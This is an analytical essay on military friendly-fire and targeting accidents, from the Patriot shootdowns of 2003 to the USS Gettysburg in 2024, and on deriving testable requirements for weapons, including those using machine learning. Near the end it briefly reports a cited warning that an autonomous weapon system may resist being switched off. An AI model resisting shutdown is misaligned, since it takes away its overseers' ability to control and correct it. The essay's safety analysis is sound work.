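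The Patriot needed such a low error rate because friendly sorties outnumbered Iraqi missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Suppose the Army wanted friendly aircraft to make up no more than 1% of engagements. With nine real missiles, it could have accepted an average of only 0.09 wrongful shootdowns in the war, or about one per 450,000 friendly sorties. The Patriot would have had to shoot down friendly aircraft at 1/22 of its actual rate.

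### What the incidents had in common

The Defense Science Board identifies three shortfalls behind the incidents. The military's encrypted IFF, Mode IV, performed "very poorly". Air-defence units did not share information well enough to know what was around them. And the Patriot's operation was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks much better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board also says there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so a reviewer should check each shortfall against each incident.

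| Factor | Tornado | F-16 | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak IFF | Yes | Possible, since better IFF might have prevented the lock-on | Unclear, since the first error was a missile that did not exist |
| Reliance on automatic functions | Yes, the crew trusted the label | Not established | Yes, in both accounts |
| Units did not know where friendly forces were | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| False missile tracks | No | No | Yes |

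There is therefore strong evidence that reliance on automation contributed to both shootdowns, but strong evidence for weak IFF only in the Tornado's case. Ding treats IFF as central to all three incidents and says that Raytheon, the Patriot's main contractor, developed the technology that performed poorly. But the RAF board found that the battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working throughout the Tornado engagement and that the fault was in the aircraft. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, perhaps because of its poor communications. The IFF failures in this incident trace back to the Tornado's power supply and a late shipment, not to Raytheon.

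The false missile track occurred only in the F/A-18 incident. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference. Ding adds that neighbouring Patriot radars could create false tracks when they followed the same aircraft. One of his two sources for this is a paper by Theodore Postol of MIT, and the paper's title calls it "An Informed Guess". A reviewer could use this incident to justify testing neighbouring radars together, but should not describe false tracks as a general cause of Patriot fratricide.

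### How far back each investigator went

Investigators often stop where their authority ends, even when the causes of an accident go back further. The RAF board traced the Tornado accident to the Patriot's settings, its crew's training and the planning of the airspace. The Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. Yet most of the recommendations that the Ministry of Defence lists are about British equipment and joint planning, such as a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Britain could not change the Patriot, so the board's only requests about it were that US investigators receive the board's full report and that British liaison officers follow up.

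The Defense Science Board had to advise on the Patriot's future development, and its analysis went back as far as the system's software, displays and operating philosophy. It noted that the weakness in Mode IV had appeared in many training exercises and said it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it, but did not explain why the problem had persisted.

Hawley went further, noting that operational tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully correct this, and crew training never covered it. The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines that required little judgement. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) supports part of this with an Army briefing from July 2003, a year before Hawley's team started work. According to the briefing, Patriot officers had trained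 mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

Hawley had reasons to look for early causes. The general who commissioned the study had asked him "how we got to" the incidents and did not want another analysis of them. Hawley had also warned against using the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and he reports that a member of the Army's investigating team told him it had "predicted everything". Such an early warning would be strong evidence because it could not reflect hindsight, but the 1992 version was unpublished and he cites one from 2005, so a reviewer should ask for the original.

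Ding traces the accident back furthest, to a software contract that Raytheon won in 1985 and to the waterfall model of development. He relies heavily on Hawley's publications and an interview with him, so a reviewer should not count the two as independent sources. In his 2007 report, Hawley spreads the blame among software engineers, trainers, commanders and others, while Ding focuses mainly on how the Army bought the system.

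Events after the war only partly support Ding. The Army rewrote the Patriot's software to address the problems of 2003, but when it tested the new version in 2006, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. Hawley also says that the crews in the test were badly trained, so we can't tell from the result whether the remaining fault was in the design or the training.

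Some evidence of poor development is irrelevant to these accidents. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that the Army had run only four operational tests of the newest Patriot missile, in which two of seven missiles destroyed their targets. Those results are a good reason to doubt that the missile was ready for war, but they measure how often missiles hit what they were fired at. In 2003, the Patriots destroyed two aircraft that they should never have engaged.

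### Checking that two analysts agree

Analysts may disagree about whether a problem lies in training or design. The Patriot's broad missile criteria could be classed as a design decision, because engineers programmed them, or as an operational one, if the Army could have adjusted them before the war. Accounts of the immediate cause can also differ. In the summary of the Tornado inquiry, the Ministry of Defence says the immediate cause was a Patriot missile destroying the aircraft. In Caplin (2004), a statement to Parliament published at the same time, the defence minister says it was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft. An analyst who started from the first account would have no human decision to classify.

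To check this, two analysts should classify the same list of factors separately, without seeing each other's answers. Suppose they sort 40 factors into those that arose before the weapon entered service and those that arose afterwards, and agree on 30. That is 75% agreement, but they would have agreed on some factors by luck. If each puts half of the factors in each group, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

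κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.5.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With the same 75% agreement, if both analysts put 80% of the factors in the "before" group, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.22. This could easily happen if both analysts expect to find design flaws. Forty factors is also a small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for a kappa of 0.5 runs from about 0.23 to 0.77.

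If the analysts' kappa is 0.5, their review shouldn't present "60% of the causes arose in development" as a measurement. They should find out which factors they disagreed on, write a clearer rule for classifying them, and test the rule on factors they have not yet classified. They should publish the first kappa as well as the later one. High agreement still wouldn't prove them right, because two people who learned the same theory can make the same mistake.

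### When to stop

Any weapon accident can be traced back to procurement, because someone had to buy the weapon. A reviewer could trace it further, to the legislature that paid for the weapon or to the Cold War. Tracing an accident to a contract is therefore not evidence that the contract mattered.

A better test is whether a different decision, available at the time, would have changed the event. The reviewer keeps going back while earlier decisions pass, and stops when they can no longer name a specific alternative or say what it would have changed. Several decisions behind one accident can pass. Passing doesn't prove that the alternative was better overall. If every battery had been in semi-automatic mode, the F/A-18 might have survived, but Hawley says that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an engagement.

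Ding's broadest claim, that the waterfall model led to the 2003 incidents, cannot be established as it stands, because nobody can say what software the Army would have had in 2003 if Raytheon had consulted users more often since 1985. Ding also suggests, more narrowly, that earlier feedback could have shown the need for targeting software that crews could adapt to the local threat. Investigators could test this by checking the Tornado's recorded flight path against criteria limited to Iraqi missiles. If the Patriot no longer classified the Tornado as a missile, the missing feature would have mattered. The reviewer would then have to find out whether anyone could reasonably have asked for the feature, and whether the Army already had such a setting and did not use it, in which case the decision belonged to the people who configured the batteries.

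The Army's failure to warn crews about misclassification meets the standard more easily, at least for the Tornado. The Army had the test results, and a warning would have taken little effort. A crew that knew of the problem might have waited, and the RAF board thought waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. For the F/A-18, a warning would have made little difference if the launcher fired automatically, though it might have helped if an operator approved the shot.

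The tactical director in the F/A-18 case is harder to judge. An Army board thought he had enough evidence to stop the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand because he did not. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft. The director could have aborted the missile, but whether he had reason to depends on what his screen showed in the seconds after launch.

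The same test can show whether a later reform would have applied to the accidents that prompted it. According to Brookings, the Army's manual now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, to reduce the risk of fratricide. Crews still typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. In 2003, the Patriot labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so the rule would not have applied to either aircraft.

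## Turning findings from several accidents into requirements

A finding describes a particular weapon in a past accident, but a builder needs instructions for a weapon that may not exist yet. The reviewer first works out the mechanism, meaning how the condition identified in the finding made the accident more likely. From this, the reviewer derives a general constraint that must hold wherever the same mechanism could operate. The reviewer then turns the constraint into a testable requirement, designs the test, and names an owner. The owner is the holder of a particular post, who must show that the system complies and is accountable if it does not.

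Most bad requirements are either too narrow, applying only to the equipment that failed, or too broad to test. In *Effective Governance Through Precise Common Understanding*, Prestes (2025) similarly warns that in AI regulation, definitions written in English are often ambiguous, and specifying a system too loosely or too tightly can lead to preventable risks or missed opportunities. The time limits and sample sizes in the examples below are only illustrations.

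### An altitude display without a trend

On the Vincennes, no display showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so nobody could quickly check a spoken report that one was descending. More generally, when a crew judges a target's intentions from how a quantity such as altitude changes, the system must calculate that change and display it.

"Aegis shall put an altitude arrow on its large screens" is too narrow, because it would do nothing for the crew of an anti-drone gun who judge threats by closing speed. "Displays shall support situational awareness" applies to every weapon but gives a tester nothing to measure. A usable version might read:

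> For each track the weapon can engage, the display used by the person who approves firing shall show whether altitude, speed and predicted closest approach are rising, falling or steady. If the data are more than five seconds old, it shall show that instead.

A tester can play 1,000 simulated tracks through the display and compare what it shows with the true flight paths. This checks the software but not whether the crew looks at the display. The Vincennes's air-warfare adviser relied on what he heard, so crews should also try the display in a simulator. An instructor announces that a climbing aircraft is descending, and the tester counts how many crews correct him before they fire. The contractor's chief display engineer could be responsible for the software test, and the government's test director for the crew test.

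### A track number that changed without notice

On the Vincennes, the airliner's original track number ended up assigned to a distant Navy aircraft. People remember track numbers and pass them on by voice, so if a number is reassigned without their knowledge, an operator can read accurate data about the wrong aircraft. A system must therefore not reassign an identifier while people may still be using it.

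"A ship shall not reuse its own track numbers" sounds sensible but is too narrow, because it was another ship that transmitted the old number over the data link. "The system shall maintain unambiguous track identity at all times" is too broad. Radars lose aircraft and find them again, so no system could comply, and no test could cover "all times". A better version is:

> If the system changes the identifier of a track that an operator has selected in the last ten minutes, it shall show that operator the old and new identifiers together until he acknowledges the change. No unit on the data link shall reassign the old identifier during those ten minutes.

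To test this, engineers could link two ships' systems, force 200 number changes, and interrupt the link during half of them. Whoever controls the data-link standard has to own the requirement, since the contractor for one ship can't stop another ship from using a number.

The evidence for this requirement is fairly weak, because the mix-up probably did not cause the false report of a descent. The requirement is worth having if it is cheap to implement, but the reviewer should not claim that it would have saved the airliner.

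### A known IFF defect that nobody had to fix

The Defense Science Board found that the weakness of the military's encrypted IFF had appeared in many training exercises before 2003, but did not explain why it had persisted. Divided ownership is a plausible explanation. IFF works only if the unit on the ground and the transponder in the aircraft both work. If different organisations run them, each can treat a failed exchange as the other's problem. A reviewer would need budgets and defect reports to confirm this.

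The Belgrade embassy bombing also followed a warning. In March 1999, two months before it, CIA director George Tenet issued a secret document on the weaknesses of American intelligence. According to *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000), one of his top concerns was getting databases into shape for the military's daily use. His warning did not get the problem fixed in time, and outdated databases helped to cause the bombing.

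The constraint is that every known defect that could cause a wrongful engagement needs one owner with the power to do something about it. "The Army shall repair the encrypted IFF" is too narrow, because the next defect will be in something else. "The services shall resolve known safety issues promptly" is too broad, because nobody has to act by any date. The requirement could be:

> Within 30 days of a report that an identification function failed, the programme shall name an owner. Within 90 days the owner shall fix the defect, restrict the weapon's use, or sign a one-year acceptance of the risk. Until the defect is fixed, crews shall receive a description of the defect and the conditions that trigger it.

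An auditor should start from the exercise reports, because the programme's list of defects would omit any that nobody had registered. If the auditor draws 50 reports at random and finds that every one has an owner, he can be 95% confident that at least 94% of all the reports do. The owner should have authority over both the ground and the aircraft programmes.

This requirement might not have saved the Tornado, whose IFF failed because of a fault in the aircraft. Stronger evidence for it comes from defects that the Army knew about but explained badly or not at all to its crews, such as the Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft and the clock error at Dhahran.

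### The embassy bombing and the source of target data

In 1999 American planners wanted to hit the headquarters of Yugoslavia's Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement. They had its street address but needed coordinates. Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, told Congress that an intelligence officer tried to locate the building from three maps, none of which showed it. The officer used a land-navigation technique that gives only an approximate position and picked the Chinese embassy, some 300 metres from the real headquarters. (Cummings calls the target a warehouse and puts it about 500 yards away.)

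Several checks then failed for related reasons. The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found it. The target package contained no warning about the location, so military reviewers assumed the location was accurate. They compared the coordinates with a database entry that an analyst had made from the same coordinates, which Tenet called a "circular process". The databases of protected sites still listed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away, although American officials had visited the new one.

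One intelligence officer suspected a mistake. He learned of the target by chance, remembered that the directorate was a block away, and telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. When he called again on the day of the strike, the aircraft was already on its way. The people in Europe said they had understood him to mean that the building was still a legitimate target.

Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, testified as deputy defense secretary that senior officers would have questioned the location if the target folder had named the method. He suggested adding a description of it. That remedy fits this accident, but it can go further. On the Vincennes, the label "F-14" also lost its source, which was probably a single IFF reply. A requirement that covers both cases is:

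> Every target coordinate and identity label shall carry its source, method, time and estimated error, and the approver's display shall show all four. For a planned strike, a second source not derived from the first shall confirm the location before approval.

A tester could slip 20 faulty folders into a planning exercise and count how many the approvers catch.

### Cummings's case for certification

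In Technology and Society, Cummings uses the embassy bombing to argue against "meaningful human control", the standard that many supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want. She says nobody agrees on what the term means. It could mean that a person launches the weapon, perhaps from thousands of miles away, or that a person watches until impact and can abort. In either case, she argues, people under time pressure make too many mistakes for their control to be meaningful.

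In her view, how much the weapon should do depends on uncertainty. She says the embassy strike should have had low uncertainty because the intended building was known and could not move. She thinks a Tomahawk is already better than a pilot against such targets, and errs only if people choose the wrong target or enter the wrong data. Her example of high uncertainty is the Black Hawk shootdown, where pilots had to identify moving aircraft quickly. Computer vision was too unreliable for that in 2019, so she would leave the task to people for now. If machines ever proved better, she thinks armed forces would be obliged to use them.

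She therefore proposes that people certify the weapon and its targets in advance, at two levels. A senior decision-maker certifies that the target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. Developers and the armed forces use rigorous testing to certify that the weapon identifies targets better than people would in similar circumstances.

The embassy bombing is awkward evidence for this. People approved the target in advance, after several reviews, but the approval process failed. The bomb hit the location it was given, so a weapon that had passed every test of its design would have hit the embassy too. Hamre also disputed that a fixed target is a certain one. He said refineries are easy to find on a photograph, but locating an office building in a city is "inherently less certain". Cummings's scale measures mainly whether the target moves, so a reviewer should also record how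 certain the planners were of the target's location and identity.

Cummings's two cases can show that people make fatal mistakes both in the cockpit and in planning. But neither case involved a weapon that identified its own target, so they offer no evidence on whether certifying a design would prevent such mistakes. Cummings concedes that engineers don't yet know how to test such systems for errors. The testing could also be extensive. Hamre said that, of more than 900 targets struck, planners had located one legitimate target in the wrong building, though he had not yet explained 14 other cases of unintended damage. If people make one such error in 900, a weapon would need about 2,700 trials in a row without an error before a tester could be 95% confident that it did better.

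Function allocation is the engineering practice of dividing tasks between people and machines. In *Lost in Translation*, Canellas and Haga (2016) propose using models of function allocation to set standards for human control and to find mismatches between authority and responsibility. Such a mismatch occurs when an autopilot flies an airliner but the crew is responsible for what the autopilot does.

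Applied to Belgrade, function allocation produces more specific requirements than certification does. The approvers were responsible for the target but lacked the information to judge its location, so they needed the source data. The officer who doubted the location had relevant information but no authority to stop the strike, and therefore needed a way to reach someone who could recall the aircraft. However, analysts using function allocation can assign only the tasks they have thought of, and nobody had thought to assign the task of checking the location method. The two approaches are compatible, because function allocation can identify what the person who signs under certification needs to know.

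### Requirements for accountability

The reviewer can separate safety requirements from accountability requirements by asking what compliance with each would have changed in the accident. A trend display might have prevented a shootdown, while a recorder would only have helped people explain it afterwards. Showing the source of target data serves both purposes, because approvers can use it beforehand and investigators can use it later.

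*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes an event recorder for civilian robots that is a useful model. It stores what the robot sensed, decided and did, and when. According to the paper, an aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep only 30 seconds. Thirty seconds would have covered only the end of the Vincennes's encounter with the airliner. A weapon's recorder should keep at least 24 hours of data and include audio from the crew's internal voice circuits, which investigators of that shootdown lacked.

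Winfield and colleagues also show how an investigation can end without producing requirements. They imagine a care robot that fails to raise the alarm after an elderly woman falls, trace the causes, and list six recommendations. One is to make the robot's microphones more sensitive. To turn this into a requirement, a reviewer would have to specify how quiet a voice the robot must detect, from how far away, and who must prove that it can.

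When a developer makes a design decision about a setting or display that affects whether a weapon fires, it should record at the time the alternatives, the objections and the name of the person who decided. An auditor could pick 20 settings and require the records within five days. Without such records, the main evidence of the argument about Aegis altitude displays is one engineer's memory.

Someone also needs the authority to stop a weapon from being fielded (delivered to units). This official's promotion should not depend on the programme meeting its schedule, and they should have to give written reasons whenever they stop a weapon or let one with a serious open defect proceed. An auditor can check those reasons, but it is harder to test whether the official is independent enough.

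The last requirement concerns supplier liability, since Cummings wants to end manufacturers' indemnity. None of the accidents here shows whether liability would have changed a design. Liability might also discourage engineers from recording objections that a court could read. A narrower contract term would make the supplier liable only for defects it knew about and did not disclose, which gives it a reason to report them. A separate clause should cover the engineers' duty to explain.

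The embassy case shows why explanation and consequences need separate requirements. Congress got an explanation from two senior officials. Tenet accepted ultimate responsibility for the intelligence failure, and Hamre told the same committee that the bombing was "our error" at the Defense Department. But Tenet also said that the CIA had given its officers no procedures for this work, and he was still assessing individual responsibility. The line of accountability that Cummings calls "quite clear" was clear mainly to people inside the American government. China wanted people punished and did not accept the American apology, according to Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing*.

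### USS Stark and the opposite failure

Requirements based on wrongful shootdowns tend to make crews slower to fire, so a reviewer should check them against an accident in which a crew reacted too late. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the US frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. According to the Navy's investigation (Department of the Navy, 2018), the captain told his tactical action officer to watch the aircraft 54 minutes before the first missile hit. At 21:03 an operator asked to warn the pilot, and the officer answered, "No, wait". The Mirage turned towards the ship at 21:05, but nobody in the combat information centre noticed. It fired at 21:07, and the missile hit at 21:09, without the Stark ever firing back.

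The crew had reasons to expect no attack. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 similar Iraqi missions in the previous nine months, and according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987), Iraqi and Iranian aircraft had often locked their radars on to American ships and always veered off. The captain said he normally kept the Phalanx, an automatic anti-missile gun, in manual mode because he feared shooting down a harmless aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. But his fear does not explain why the crew left the gun in stand-by throughout the attack, as the Navy found, without even switching it to manual.

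Checking each requirement against the Stark leads to several changes:

- **Trend display.** This would probably have helped. The officer had heard that the Mirage would pass four miles away, and after its turn the predicted distance fell almost to zero.
- **Notice of a changed identifier.** More notices could do harm. One operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said, it went off too easily. The notice should therefore be silent and appear only for tracks that the operator has selected.
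- **Source of target data.** The crew knew that the aircraft was an Iraqi Mirage and misjudged only what its pilot would do. Waiting for a second source could be fatal in self-defence, so that rule should apply only to planned strikes.
- **Owner for known defects.** The ship's automatic radar tracker was out of order, and the captain had not reported it. Withdrawing every ship with such a defect would leave others unprotected, so the owner needs the option of accepting a risk in writing.
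- **Event recorder.** The recorder must never be able to stop the weapon from firing. It also needs a shared clock, since the Navy's investigators had to move some times in another ship's radio records by a minute, in an attack that lasted about two.

The Stark case also shows the value of separating preparation from firing. Three days before the Stark was hit, a Mirage approached the destroyer USS Coontz. The destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself at 39 miles, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the decoys. The Mirage never turned towards the ship. One encounter can't show that these steps deterred the pilot, but they took little effort and harmed nobody. Requirements can therefore be strict about firing while encouraging crews to prepare early.

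The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that the Stark could have defended itself if the crew had used its combat system properly. The captain and the tactical action officer were reprimanded and left the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The Navy also changed its rules of engagement after the attack. A year later, Admiral Crowe named the "STARK tragedy" as part of the context in his review of the Vincennes shootdown for the Department of Defense. It is plausible that the memory of the Stark's crew waiting too long made the Vincennes' crew quicker to fire, though Crowe's remark does not prove it.

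### Counting both kinds of error

In a hypothetical example, a weapon's crew sees 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. Under the current rule, the crew wrongly engages 10 harmless tracks and misses 1 attacker. A stricter rule cuts the wrongful engagements to 1 but raises the missed attackers to 4.

| | Present rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful engagements, out of 990 harmless tracks | 10 | 1 |
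| Missed attackers, out of 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Share of all engagements that are wrongful | 10 of 19 (53%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Deaths if each wrongful engagement kills 2 and each missed attacker kills 37 | 57 | 150 |
| Deaths if each wrongful engagement kills 290 and each missed attacker kills 37 | 2,937 | 438 |

The stricter rule prevents nine wrongful engagements but misses three more attackers, so it is better only if a missed attacker does less than three times as much harm as a wrongful engagement. If harm is measured by the death tolls in these accidents, with the Stark as the missed attacker, the present rule is better when the Tornado is the wrongful engagement, but the stricter rule is far better when the Vincennes is.

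The answer also depends on how many tracks are hostile. If 20 of the 1,000 were hostile and the error rates stayed the same, the stricter rule would miss six more attackers to prevent about nine wrongful engagements, and the break-even point would fall from 3 to about 1.5. A setting that suits a busy air route may be wrong near an enemy airfield. The specification should therefore state the share of hostile tracks it assumes and a limit for each kind of error. A named commander should approve each change of setting, and the weapon should log each change.

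A stricter rule for firing reduces one kind of error but increases another. Some requirements could reduce both, such as a trend display that gives the crew better information. Testers should measure both kinds of error before and after adding the display.

### Which accidents support which requirements

In the table below, "supports" means that the gap was present and closing it would probably have improved the outcome or the explanation. A dash means that the accident is not relevant to the requirement.

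| Accident | Trend display | Notice of changed identifier | Owner for known defects | Event recorder | Source of target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | Weak support | — | Weak support | Supports | — |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Supports | Weak support | — | Supports | Supports |
| Dhahran, 1991 | — | — | Supports | Supports | — |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | — | — | Supports | — | Supports |
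| Tornado, 2003 | — | — | Supports | Not established | Weak support |
| F/A-18, 2003 | — | — | Not established | Not established | Weak support |
| McCain, 2017 | — | Constraint only | Weak support | — | — |

The McCain's unintended transfer of steering supports the constraint that a system should not change what people are relying on without telling them, but it does not support the requirement about identifiers. Two cells for the F/A-18 case remain open because the Army's reports on it are classified.

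Reviewers should not choose which requirements to keep by counting the accidents that support them. The evidence for the trend display comes mainly from one ship, but the display is cheap and nothing in the Stark case suggests it would do harm. A new office with power over several programmes costs more, and the Dhahran and Tornado accidents that support it involved the same weapon, with one development history. The reviewer also can't use the table to confirm the requirements, because they were based on the same accidents.

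### What carries over to machine learning

Requirements for displays, identifiers and owners need little change for a weapon that uses machine learning. A crew still needs to see whether an aircraft is climbing, whatever software labelled it. Requirements for records need additions, and requirements for the recogniser need a different kind of test.

A label from a learned recogniser may have no source that an approver can judge. An officer can question evidence such as "one IFF reply at 06:50", but "image model, 91% confident" gives no reason for the label. Colijn and Podar (2025) argue in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that operators can't understand why such systems decide as they do. Tom Keeley's chapter in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre, covers tracing a system's internal algorithms for accountability. Keeley runs a company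 that develops decision-making software, so a buyer should want an independent test. Tracing is also easiest where people wrote the rules. For a neural network, the recorder should at least save the input and the exact model version, so that investigators can rerun it and see how changing the image affects the result. The record of design decisions should include where the training data came from and what was left out of it.

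Colijn and Podar also explain why a good test result can become invalid. Developers commonly split one set of data at random, train the system on one part and test it on the other. If an enemy changes its uniforms in the autumn, a system trained on pictures taken in spring may fail, and the test will not detect this because its pictures also date from spring. Testers should therefore use data from a later time and another place, and repeat the test during a war. For the repeat tests, people must establish what the targets really were. Checking only the targets that the weapon attacked would reveal its wrongful engagements but not the attackers it missed.

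The two authors present no experiments of their own, and the risks they describe are not equally relevant to every weapon. Changing conditions can affect any trained recognition system, but their warning that a system may resist being switched off matters for one that plans its own actions and hardly applies to one that only labels images.

Even well-written requirements can be hard to verify. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report on a research workshop, calls the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem and says that learned components are typically harder to verify than systems built from explicit rules. One of its cases is a robot arm for catching space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with precise rules about time, then checked them by mathematical analysis and with monitors on the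 running system. The monitors detected faults the engineers had deliberately introduced. But some requirements that the system seemed to meet in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

A weapon could use a monitor in the same way. A small program with readable rules could compare the recogniser's label with the radar data and alert the crew when a target labelled as a diving missile is climbing. Engineers can test those rules even if they can't fully test the recogniser. If the monitor blocked shots instead of raising alerts, its specification would need to limit how often it blocks justified shots as well as how often it allows mistaken ones.

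## Testing the requirements on other accidents

A requirement nearly always seems useful when tested on the accident that inspired it. If a reviewer requires screens to show altitude trends because the Vincennes's screens didn't, the reviewer will conclude that the requirement would have helped the Vincennes. To find out whether it is useful anywhere else, the reviewer has to test it on accidents that weren't used to write it.

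Researchers can test requirements drawn from some accidents on others, much as statisticians fit a model to part of their data and check it against the rest. A review of seven accidents has few to set aside, but one team could write requirements from six and another could score them on the seventh, repeating this for each accident in turn. It is better still to publish the requirements with a date and test them on the next investigation's report, because nobody can tailor requirements to a report that doesn't exist yet.

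The best recent test case is from December 2024, when the US Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly F/A-18 fighter over the Red Sea. The requirements for displays, defects and records came from older accidents. But the Navy published its findings on the shootdown in December 2025, so anyone drafting requirements in 2026 may already have had the case in mind. This makes it a weaker test than an accident whose report the drafters had not seen.

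### Fixing the scores in advance

A reviewer who reads the new report first can stretch almost any requirement to fit it. The scores therefore need definitions beforehand:

- Addressed: the weakness was present, and compliance would probably have prevented the engagement or, for an accountability requirement, enabled someone to explain it.
- Partly addressed: the weakness was present, but compliance would have helped only if something else had also gone differently.
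- Irrelevant: the weakness was absent, or removing it would have changed nothing.
- Harmful: compliance would have made the wrongful engagement more likely or blocked a justified shot, for a reason that would apply in other engagements too.

The last condition in the definition of "harmful" matters because luck can make a good requirement look bad. Business Insider reported that a German warship mistakenly targeted a US Reaper drone in February 2024, but the missiles didn't reach it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. A requirement to repair the radar would count as harmful if we judged it only by the outcome.

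Two more rules are worth setting in advance. If the records needed for a score are missing or redacted, the reviewer leaves that score open. If two scores are equally defensible, the reviewer gives the requirement the less favourable one.

### What happened on the Gettysburg

The Gettysburg was the air-defence ship for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was fighting the Houthi movement in Yemen. The Navy heavily redacted its 152-page investigation report before releasing it. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) draws a timeline from the report, and *Five minutes of chaos* (Marine Corps Times, 2025) adds what happened on the command circuits.

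| Time (GMT), 21 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg lost Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of ships and aircraft; it returned just after 21:00 |
| 20:03 | Strike aircraft reported releasing their weapons over Yemen; a radar aircraft tracked eight more incoming threats |
| 21:51 | The strike aircraft were back on the carrier, but defensive patrols and refuelling aircraft were still flying |
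| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detected two approaching tracks |
| 23:24 | The ship announced that it was engaging the first track, and fired |
| About 40 seconds later | It fired at the second |
| 23:25 | The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on the supposed missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us" |

Marine Corps Times reports that the shots were fired between 23:25 and 23:26, about a minute later than Shukla does. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile hit, and they survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

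The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles, and real ones had been in the air that night. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports, citing a US official, that the strike group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. People on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the jets appeared on their screens as "unknown". According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the watch was changing at about this time, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar aircraft overhead had a fault.

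The ship's identification equipment was also failing. Investigators quoted in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* found that its IFF system showed old replies, failed to show some encrypted ones, and did not always match replies with shared radar tracks. The people on watch did not know it was failing.

Under the Pentagon's directive, the Gettysburg's weapon counts as semi-autonomous for these shots because people selected the targets. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This resembles automation bias, but the published accounts don't establish that Aegis itself labelled the jets as missiles. The crew seem to have treated the lack of a friendly signal as evidence of an enemy.

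### Scoring the requirements

The trend display scores "irrelevant" for this accident. The first jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots on its approach to the carrier, so the display would presumably have shown it descending. That would have fitted the Gettysburg crew's belief that the jet was a missile, whereas the true trend contradicted what the Vincennes crew believed. The display might also have shown the jet slowing down to land, which an attacking missile would not do, but the published accounts don't give the jet's speed over time, so the rule for doubtful cases applies.

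The requirement that every known defect have an owner does better. The Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's interoperability system early in the deployment, according to Business Insider. Shukla reports that the watch log recorded an average of 11 IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown. Five occurred in the last five hours, more than twice that rate, and nobody reported them to the strike group. Under this requirement, crews must receive a description of any unfixed defect, which might have made the watch doubt a missing IFF reply.

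But the requirement's deadlines are too long for a ship going into combat. The strike group deployed in September. If someone had reported the IFF defect on 1 October, the owner would have had until 30 December to fix it, restrict the weapon's use or accept the risk. The Gettysburg fired eight days before that deadline. The clock also starts only when someone reports a defect, and Shukla's account suggests why a defect might go unreported. He quotes a Navy definition under which a "casualty" is a fault that the crew can't correct within 48 hours. A fault that disappears after a reset doesn't meet that definition, although the log evidently used the word more loosely. It would be safer to start the clock automatically when the system records a failure.

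The requirement also treats each defect separately, so "partly addressed" is a fair score. The Gettysburg had known problems with IFF, Link 16 and the network that lets ships and aircraft share radar data. Three owners could each have accepted one defect, assuming the other two systems would catch a mistake. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess "the total risk accumulated" in the strike group.

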